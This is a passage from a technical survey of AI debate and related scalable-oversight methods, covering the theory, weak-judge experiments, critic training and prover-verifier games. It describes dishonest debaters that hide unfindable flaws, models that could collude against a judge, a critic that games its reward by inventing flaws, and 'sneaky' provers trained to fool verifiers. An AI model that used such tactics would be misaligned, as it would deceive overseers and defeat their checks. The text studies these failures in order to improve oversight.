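One network can play both sides, as in self-play for Go, so each player's opponent improves as fast as the player does. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using it to judge most debates. After training, the debating model can answer questions without a debate.

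The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is true, a player that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so honesty should be the best strategy. The zero-sum design also matters, because if the judge could reward both players for seeming honest, they could agree on a lie.

Irving and colleagues tried the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that could see only six pixels, and they fixed it in advance because training it during the game would have required the right answers. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from random pixels. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit at the start. The players chose their moves with a search algorithm, so the experiment shows that an honest player can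 win this game, but not that a model would learn to be honest by training on it.

### How a long dispute narrows to one step

A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, the generator claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. The judge can add and can test one number, but has no time to test all 64. The generator must give a separate count for each half of the range, and the critic picks the half it thinks is wrong.

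| Range in dispute | Generator's count | True count | How the generator splits its count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 49–50, 0 in 51–52 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 | 49 is prime, 50 is not |

The judge now only has to notice that 49 is 7 × 7, and the critic wins. The two halves must add up to the total, so a false total always leaves at least one false half for the critic to pick. If the generator had said 18 and split it correctly, the critic could only have led the judge to a true statement and would have lost. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute about the first trillion numbers would take about 40 splits.

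### The complexity result and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The judge needs only polynomial time. Without a debate, the same judge could check only answers that come with a short proof, such as a completed sudoku.

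In a debate about question $q$, the generator can force a win if

$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) = 1$$

where $H$ is the judge's rule. In words, the generator has an opening statement such that, whatever the critic replies, it has a further statement, and so on until the judge agrees. For every problem in PSPACE, there is a rule $H$ that makes this true exactly when the generator's answer is right.

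The theorem assumes that the judge applies the rule without mistakes and that both players play perfectly, however much computation this takes. In the example, the critic had to know the true count for each half, which is far more work than checking 49. Real judges make mistakes. Tests of whether a critic makes them more accurate, including the one in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), have had mixed results.

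The theorem also doesn't show that training will find perfect play. Irving and colleagues worry that both players might become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then be beaten by a player that starts lying again. They present the theorem as an analogy, which seems right given how much it leaves out.

### Flaws that neither player can find

The assumption of unlimited computation turned out to be a serious problem. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither player can find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are.

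Suppose a dishonest generator claims a composite number is prime. It argues that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because knowing which would help it factor the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. If the generator splits them into a million ranges and only one contains a factor, a critic that picks at random will find it in about one in a million debates. In the other debates, the judge checks a true statement and the generator wins.

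It's hard to fix this by changing who wins when nobody finds a flaw, because a dishonest critic can also claim that a long, correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would reject correct arguments if it sided with critics who can't locate a flaw, and accept obfuscated ones if it didn't.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 itself would fool a judge, since the critic could explain that factoring is hard. They are more concerned about their debates between people on physics problems. For every problem they had been studying, they believe a dishonest player could build an argument that looked like an honest one. The player would find a related claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, argue for it, and repeat. After enough repetitions, the player could rely on several false claims that all sound reasonable.

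They conclude that bounded players can establish an argument only if picking steps at random would be likely to expose a flaw, so the argument must be short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Each of the main replies to the problem uses one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the generator to write out every step before the critic responds. The critic then points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. To use the RSA trick, the generator would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which it can't do in any reasonable time.

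If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest player needs time proportional to about $T \log T$, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets. The method is called "doubly-efficient" because the honest player is efficient and the judge is even more efficient.

When people disagree about a judgment, the generator must also predict what share of them would agree with it. For example, if it leaves a study out of a review of caffeine and learning because of a flaw in the study's methods, it might predict that three-quarters of people would agree that the flaw is there. If the critic disputes this prediction, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the result with the prediction. Both players contribute to a random number that decides how the argument continues, so neither can choose a convenient outcome.

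When human judgements are noisy, the guarantee needs one more condition. If the probabilities of the human answers change by at most $\varepsilon$, the probability of the final result must change by less than $K\varepsilon$. The number of judgements then grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. It can still be very large. For $K = 1$, the published rules require about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, though the constants were probably chosen to make the proof simple.

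The more basic limitation is that the generator must be able to write the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short. For example, if the argument's length grows with the cube of the reasoning's length, 1,000 steps of reasoning become a billion steps of argument. The players would then have to return to splitting claims into parts, and the problem of hidden flaws would return too.

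### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. The generator, called the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each combination of true and false subclaims. The generator then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes and marks that probability as too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until the players reach one that the judge can check.

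In each round, the generator's reward is

$$w \cdot a\,(z - \hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the critic's earlier probability for the claim, and $a$ is 1 if the generator called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value of $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 otherwise. In the last round it comes from the judge. In earlier rounds it comes from the critic's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the reward tests whether the critic is consistent. The critic gets the same amount with the opposite sign. The weight $w$ grows from round to round, so that an honest generator that eventually catches the critic gains more than it lost earlier.

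To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose a false claim rests on four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The critic can say that each is 75% likely to be true and that there is no chance that all four are. If the judge checks a subclaim that the generator picked at random and called underestimated, the generator's average reward (with $w = 1$) is

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 0.25 - \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0.75 = 0$$

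So the generator gains nothing from a flaw that it can't locate either. It gets a small reward at the start of the debate if its original answer agrees with the critic's estimate. The critic can keep most of the generator's other rewards close to zero, so the best way for the generator to earn more is to give correct answers.

An honest generator needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any one subclaim. Formally, if each subclaim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a $\rho\varepsilon$ chance of changing, where $\rho$ measures the argument's sensitivity. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies found. If two-thirds of them support it, $\rho$ is 4. If 50 out of 99 support it, one bad study can reverse the majority, and $\rho$ is 50. A mathematical proof, in which every step must be right, is also very sensitive.

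The theorem shows that an honest generator earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the critic does, if it can answer all its own subclaims and has a suitably stable argument. Here $d$ is the number of levels of splitting. The theorem also shows that for any generator, some critic limits its average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions it answers correctly. If no stable argument exists, the generator may lose even though its answer is right, so the game rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

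Together, these results imply that the generator answers nearly all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator commits first to the strategy that works best against the other player's best response. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the generator could still win with a wrong answer to some of them.

Several problems call for caution about using this for training. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, the honest generator's guaranteed reward is only 1/256. The critic's computation also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims. The relevant factor in the bound is about 4,000 for four subclaims and a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists by constructing it step by step, but each step needs the right answers, so nobody could build a critic this way. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem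 caused by the original definition of stability.

A newer game, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger guarantee for the same kind of argument. The critic can either show that an argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or pick a subclaim at random according to a fixed rule. Suppose the generator falsely says that most studies support a conclusion, and lists two-thirds of all the studies as supporting it. At least a quarter of the studies on its list must then be misrepresented, so the critic has at least a 25% chance of picking a misrepresented study without knowing which ones they are.

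Here honesty is the best strategy whatever the other player does, and the guarantee applies to each question separately. With several levels of splitting, the critic's chance of reaching a false claim is only guaranteed to be at least $1/\rho^d$, so the players may have to repeat the debate many times. Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better if it can only ask for human judgements and uses no knowledge of how people make them. None of these games can therefore handle very sensitive arguments unless the theory can assume more about human judgement.

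### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

The theorems describe what happens at an equilibrium, but *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also relies on training to move towards one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried such training with prover-estimator debate and saw almost no learning.

Their players were two copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. The players debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models acted as the final judge. The critic trained after every round of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. The generator trained with GRPO after every fifth round, with a reward for exposing the critic's mistakes and reaching the right answer.

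The critic's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the generator's reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims were barely related to the original claim, and the critic gave probabilities close to 50% even though it could see the passage. These problems probably made each other worse. If the subclaims are incoherent, the judge's verdicts on them are noisy, and the critic has little to learn from. The generator then can't find consistent mistakes to exploit.

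Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training won't necessarily find an equilibrium that rewards honesty. This is plausible, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They say that the players converged to degenerate strategies, yet the generator barely changed from the original model. The 1B generator received only about 20 updates over at most 100 rounds of training. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscation. The result mostly shows that small models couldn't do the basic tasks the game requires, so it leaves open whether larger ones could learn to play it well.

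There are also theoretical reasons to think learning to debate is harder than playing the game well. Earlier proofs mostly assume that the players know how the judge decides, but in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), they have to learn this from the verdicts. On some problems, opposed players never learn the right answers, while cooperating players learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. The judge's errors can also multiply the number of mistakes. For any constant $d$ above 1, there are problems where the best learner makes $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, but $k$ wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to $dk$. These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show how often either difficulty would occur with language models.

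### How the two games differ

A challenger earns reward for writing a problem of the right difficulty, while a critic earns it by influencing the verdict on the generator's answer. The table compares a typical challenger and solver loop with the basic generator and critic version of debate.

| | Challenger and solver loop | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers, and for what reward | The solver, for a correct answer or one that matches the vote | The generator, for convincing the judge |
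| What the other player is rewarded for | Problems that the solver sometimes gets right | Convincing the judge that the answer is wrong |
| What supplies the truth | A program, proof checker, document or vote | The judge, with help from the critic |
| What an equilibrium would guarantee | Nothing about truth if the answers come from a vote | Correct answers, if the theorem's conditions hold |
| If the answering player dominates | The solver always succeeds and stops learning | False answers can win because the critic can't refute them |
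| If the other player dominates | The solver always fails and GRPO has nothing to reinforce | True answers can lose because the generator can't defend them |

Most challenger and solver loops are not zero-sum. In R-Zero, for example, when the challenger replaces a question that always gets the same answer with one that splits the solver's answers evenly, its reward rises by more than the solver's falls. Language Self-Play is an exception when it uses directly opposed rewards, but when it adds a quality score that rewards both players, the game is no longer zero-sum.

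Liu, Qi and colleagues, who used epiplexity to study why loops stall, say that these loops have no Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone) and are closer to an automatic curriculum. The comparison with a curriculum is helpful, but the claim about equilibria is too strong, because any game with finitely many strategies has at least one equilibrium if the players can randomise.

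The main difficulty is that the answers at equilibrium may be unrelated to the truth. Suppose R-Zero's solver has collapsed into answering 0 to every question. The solver already gets the full reward, and the challenger gets nothing whatever question it writes, so neither can do better by changing its strategy. This is an equilibrium, even though nearly all the answers may be wrong. Scoring the answers against ground truth rules it out.

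An imbalance between the players could do more harm in debate than in a loop with reliable answers, where it only stops the learning. In debate, training rewards the generator for false answers if it can hide flaws better than the critic can find them. Using the same network for both roles keeps their general ability equal, but it doesn't make finding a flaw as easy as hiding one.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider it unrealistic to rely on two equally capable models, one of which is truthful, and they remove the critic. In one of their methods, a single model proves that it carried out a computation correctly, and the judge checks a sample of the human judgements the model used. This works if the result would stay the same even when a small share $\varepsilon$ of those judgements were wrong, and the number of checks grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon$. The method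 doesn't need equally matched players, but like prover-estimator debate, it can't handle an argument that one wrong judgement would overturn.

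## When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate is useful for training only if the judge's verdicts are accurate enough to learn from. Researchers often test this without training any models, by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no critic replies. If the judge is equally accurate in both, the critic hasn't helped.

In early experiments, how much debate helped a weaker judge depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. As Elasky and colleagues point out in their review of this work, the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of it probably came from the debaters quoting evidence. Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, tested weak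 judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems where the judge could see everything the debaters could, and found smaller gains over consultancy.

### Debate and consultancy on checkable problems

Elasky and colleagues studied this harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed solution. The generator writes the solution, and the critic decides whether to agree with it. Both then argue for their views, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the generator defends its solution alone. In some earlier experiments, the consultant had to defend an assigned answer even if it was wrong, which probably made consultancy look worse than it is.

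The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers, so the experimenters could check the verdicts. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which combines its performance on correct and wrong solutions. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, $FP$ is the number of wrong ones it approves, and $FN$ is the number of correct ones it rejects. The same calculation for wrong solutions gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 37.5 out of 100, because it scores 75 on correct solutions and 0 on wrong ones.

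In the original experiments, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on three of five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no difference on the other two. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, because the consultancy score rose. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for all eight pairings. "Answer only" means the judge saw the solution with no arguments for or against it.

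| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
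| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |

The update counts five of the eight pairings as successes for debate, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. The consultant had lowered its score by almost 7 points, and adding a critic only restored it. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, debate helped in four of the eight pairings.

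Where debate helped in the original experiments, it mostly reduced false approvals. The share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Reducing false approvals matters more for training than reducing false rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the mistake, while rejecting a correct one only loses a good example. A critic can give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

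A commenter on the June update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly, because consultancy tends to make judges approve more solutions and the metric can penalise that. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 50, but one that approves nine in ten at random scores about 40. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect accounts for only about one point for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Debate also raised that judge's plain accuracy by 7.6 points, and raised accuracy by about 11 points on both logic pairings, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the gains.

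### What the judge does with the criticism

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The three original pairings that gained from debate met both conditions. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge working alone, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. In sampled transcripts where the gpt-oss judge reached the right verdict, it had checked the solution itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one.

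The need for a better critic is plausible, and it explains the results better than an alternative that Elasky and colleagues considered. In all five pairings, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage can't explain why only three pairings gained. But with only five pairings, a measure unrelated to the outcome would rank the three successes above the two failures one time in ten.

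The evidence that the judge must do its own checking is weaker, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. The June update gives another reason for doubt. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it classified correctly) fell from 87.5% when the critic was right to 46.6% when the critic was wrong, even though the judge had appeared to do its own checking in nearly all the reviewed transcripts. Some of the fall must come from harder questions, since those are the ones a critic gets wrong. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

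When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, its scores in the successful original pairings were statistically indistinguishable from those in full debates, and its verdicts were the same 94 to 99% of the time. One independent critique therefore provides nearly all the benefit of a full debate with less computation. This result concerns only the accuracy of verdicts, and rebuttals could still be useful in training.

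The critic in these experiments can agree with the generator and gets no reward for winning. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 said the setup sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, which seems fair. The results show that a good second opinion helps a weak judge, which is a weaker claim than saying honest arguments beat dishonest ones.

### People and models judging factual claims

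*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to the original proposal. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about a scientific or technological development, one true and one false, with three short turns each. Because the same model argued for both sides, the judge could gain nothing by simply trusting a debater.

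Five of the experiments used people as judges, 507 in total, and more than 40 used language models. A judge can answer correctly after a debate just because they already knew the answer. To control for this, Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's belief before the debate, and arranged for about half of the people in each condition to start with a mistaken view of the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also give the wrong answer to a question about American policy towards them. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence their answer.

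The table shows accuracy before and after. The models in it had no beliefs added by the experimenters.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
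| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The rise for people who read a debate was statistically significant, and among the models, GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were too. People also did fairly well, with 58.4% correct, when the final question was about a related claim the debate hadn't covered, but this could have been chance.

The human result is encouraging but uncertain. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, the 8.8-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. The other experiments provide better evidence, since accuracy rose by 4 to 16 points in all four groups that read a debate. The consultant also had to defend the false claim half the time, which makes consultancy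 a weaker alternative to debate here than in the work of Elasky and colleagues.

The title's contrast between people and models is too strong. Most of the commercial models already knew the facts, so debate had little room to improve their answers, and even Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate after its decline than people were after their gain. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by instructing models to hold a mistaken view. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but made little difference to three other commercial models. The same instructions also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so the results may partly measure how each model handled conflicting instructions.

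The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Elasky and colleagues found gains for model judges when the critic had a better opinion that the judge could simply adopt. Carro and colleagues removed that shortcut, so the model judges had to weigh the arguments themselves, and the results were mixed. The clearest warning is Gemma 3 4B's fall to about chance, which suggests that a persuasive false argument can cancel out what a weak judge already knows. Debate's effect on people is more promising, but the debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win.

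### Settling the disagreement before the judge decides

If weak judges struggle to choose between opposing arguments, the debaters could try to agree first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, 2026) tested this on 620 graduate-level questions where two strong models had given different answers, one of them right. In each turn, both models identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. After at most five turns, a much weaker model reads the discussion and decides.

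| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better of the two strong models alone | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two answers at random would have been right half the time, so the debates did not help these judges choose. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judge contributed almost nothing. The strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues checked, the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The method therefore depends on the strong models persuading each other of the right answer. On the hardest questions, one pair of models got about 38% right this way, compared with about 57% for two independent consultants.

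Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest. This is a serious limitation for oversight, because a judge that accepts any answer they agree on can't protect against two models that make the same mistake or have learned to collude against it. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did slightly better with opposing arguments.

Papers also use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. There is no separate judge, so the outcome depends on which answer most of the models give. This method is closer to choosing a pseudo-label than to the debates in this section.

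Experiments by Carro and colleagues show the risk of this. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with conflicting beliefs read a debate and then discussed it. Requiring them to agree on an answer lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that was alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion did help seven-member panels with a mixture of models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Combining the votes of people who had read a debate gave 62.5% accuracy, but a separate experiment found no improvement when people discussed the debate afterwards.

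### Training critics on planted errors

A better critic would help with all the methods that use one, but training it requires some way to tell whether its criticism is right. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers described each bug and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three tries. The descriptions served as a reference for rating new critiques, and a reward model was trained on the ratings. The new critic, CriticGPT, then learned through reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

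CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a judge to reject good code. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so it seems more useful as an assistant than as a replacement for the reviewer.

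*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the programmers with a second model. This "sneaky generator" takes one correct step from a mathematical solution and makes it wrong, for example by introducing a calculation error. A separate solver then tries several times to finish the problem from each version of the step. The altered step counts as an error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. This test avoids asking another model to judge the step, but it excludes mistakes that the solver can recover from, which a critic should also catch.

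The critic then tries to find the error. It gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it doesn't, and the sneaky generator gets the opposite. Both players are seven-billion-parameter Qwen models. Over two rounds, the critic's average accuracy on correct and wrong steps rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a test with human labels. A reasoning model of the same size reached 75.2% with no special training as a critic, so the trained critic had only a small advantage over a well-prompted reasoning model.

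The game had to be fairly even for the critic to improve. After the first round, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues went back to the original critic, which the same generator could fool 32.5% of the time, and trained it on a mixture of those games and the earlier ones. This produced the 77.7% result. A similar problem arises when a challenger's questions become too easy for the solver, but the solver then merely learns nothing, while the critic here got worse.

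A critic's average accuracy can also rise while it catches fewer errors, which is a weakness that matters for debate. On DeltaBench, a test with longer reasoning, training raised the critic's average from 54.9% to 60.5% only because it accepted many more correct steps. The share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The method also relies on human labels, since the critic's initial training used about 21,800 critiques that the researchers had filtered with human annotations. Even so, the critic helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score on MATH-500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0% when it used the critic to check each step and retried the rejected ones.

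*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses planted errors to train the solver instead. The model corrupts part of its own correct reasoning, then gets a reward for reaching the right answer from the corrupted version.

A critic rewarded only for its verdict can correctly reject an answer for a reason that makes no sense, and planting errors doesn't fix this. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the example of counting the triples of numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ from 1 to 5 for which $(a+b)(a+c)(b+c)$ isn't divisible by 4. The right answer is 48, and an untrained checker correctly rejected a solution that gave 54. But in its explanation, the checker accepted the solution's logic for the case where all three sums are odd. That case can't occur, because the three sums add up to $2(a+b+c)$, which is even.

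A critic can earn full marks for criticism that would mislead a judge who tried to learn from it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this problem in training a model to grade proofs, where the grader could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The remedy was to train a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. This should make the criticism more reliable, but the second model's judgement also has to be right.

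### Prover-verifier games

A developer could train the generator to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of adding a critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. The generator, called the prover, plays two roles depending on its prompt. It earns reward for convincing a small judge, called the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier trains on labelled solutions from both roles, and the game then repeats with the improved verifier.

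The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of an idealised version of the game has this property. In practice, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find convincing mistakes, which suggests that the verifier was becoming harder to fool. Training worked with a verifier whose pretraining took about a thousandth of the prover's compute, but it became unstable with one ten times smaller. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

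Human contractors who played no part in the training had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. Training the prover only to get correct answers made its solutions harder for them to judge. After training in the game, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This is reasonable evidence that writing for a small verifier can also help people, at least on easy mathematics. Each person saw one solution at a time with no opposing argument, so the test was closer to consultancy than to debate.

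The easier solutions were also less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the prover reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To avoid this loss, they leave the solver unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. The translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, but loses reward for convincing it when that answer is wrong.

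With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. The ordinary game reached only 22.3%, although Kim and Lee suggest that this may be partly because the model had no space to reason before writing the solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge. Both versions of the game need problems with known answers to train the verifier, so using them on other questions would depend on the verifier's skill carrying over.

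## What happens when models are trained by debate

In most of the debates described so far, the models were prompted to argue but not trained to. Training is a harder test of debate, because a model that is rewarded based on a judge's verdicts will learn to make whatever arguments persuade that judge, whether or not they are true. A judge that is accurate before training may be much less accurate after a few hundred updates.

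### Early training with assigned answers

In the first attempts, researchers trained models to argue for assigned answers. In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two copies of the model read the passage, and each argued for one of two answers without seeing the other's argument. The judge couldn't read the passage, but software marked which quotations came from it. A debater's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the other answer.

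Debaters from later in training won more debates. The judge's accuracy also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 steps, but this came from training the judge on the correct answers at the same time. For a given version of the judge, stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts.

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did find such a link. The debaters were Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. For each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training made it more likely to produce the one that did better with the judge. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the model before this training. The judge's accuracy on 433 test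 questions rose by 4 points, or about 17 questions. Consultants also became more convincing with training, but training them did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the passage as before, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they hadn't trained with. Their win rates with GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the consultants were partly learning the original judge's weaknesses.

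Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers and never saw each other's speeches. It was just as accurate after single-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal. Since the judge couldn't read the passage, it probably benefited mainly from seeing quotations that supported both answers.

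In both studies, the debaters could not choose their answers, so training could change only their arguments. A developer would want debate to improve the answers, so three studies from 2026 let the generator choose its answer and measured how often the answer was correct.

### A critic that wins with empty criticism

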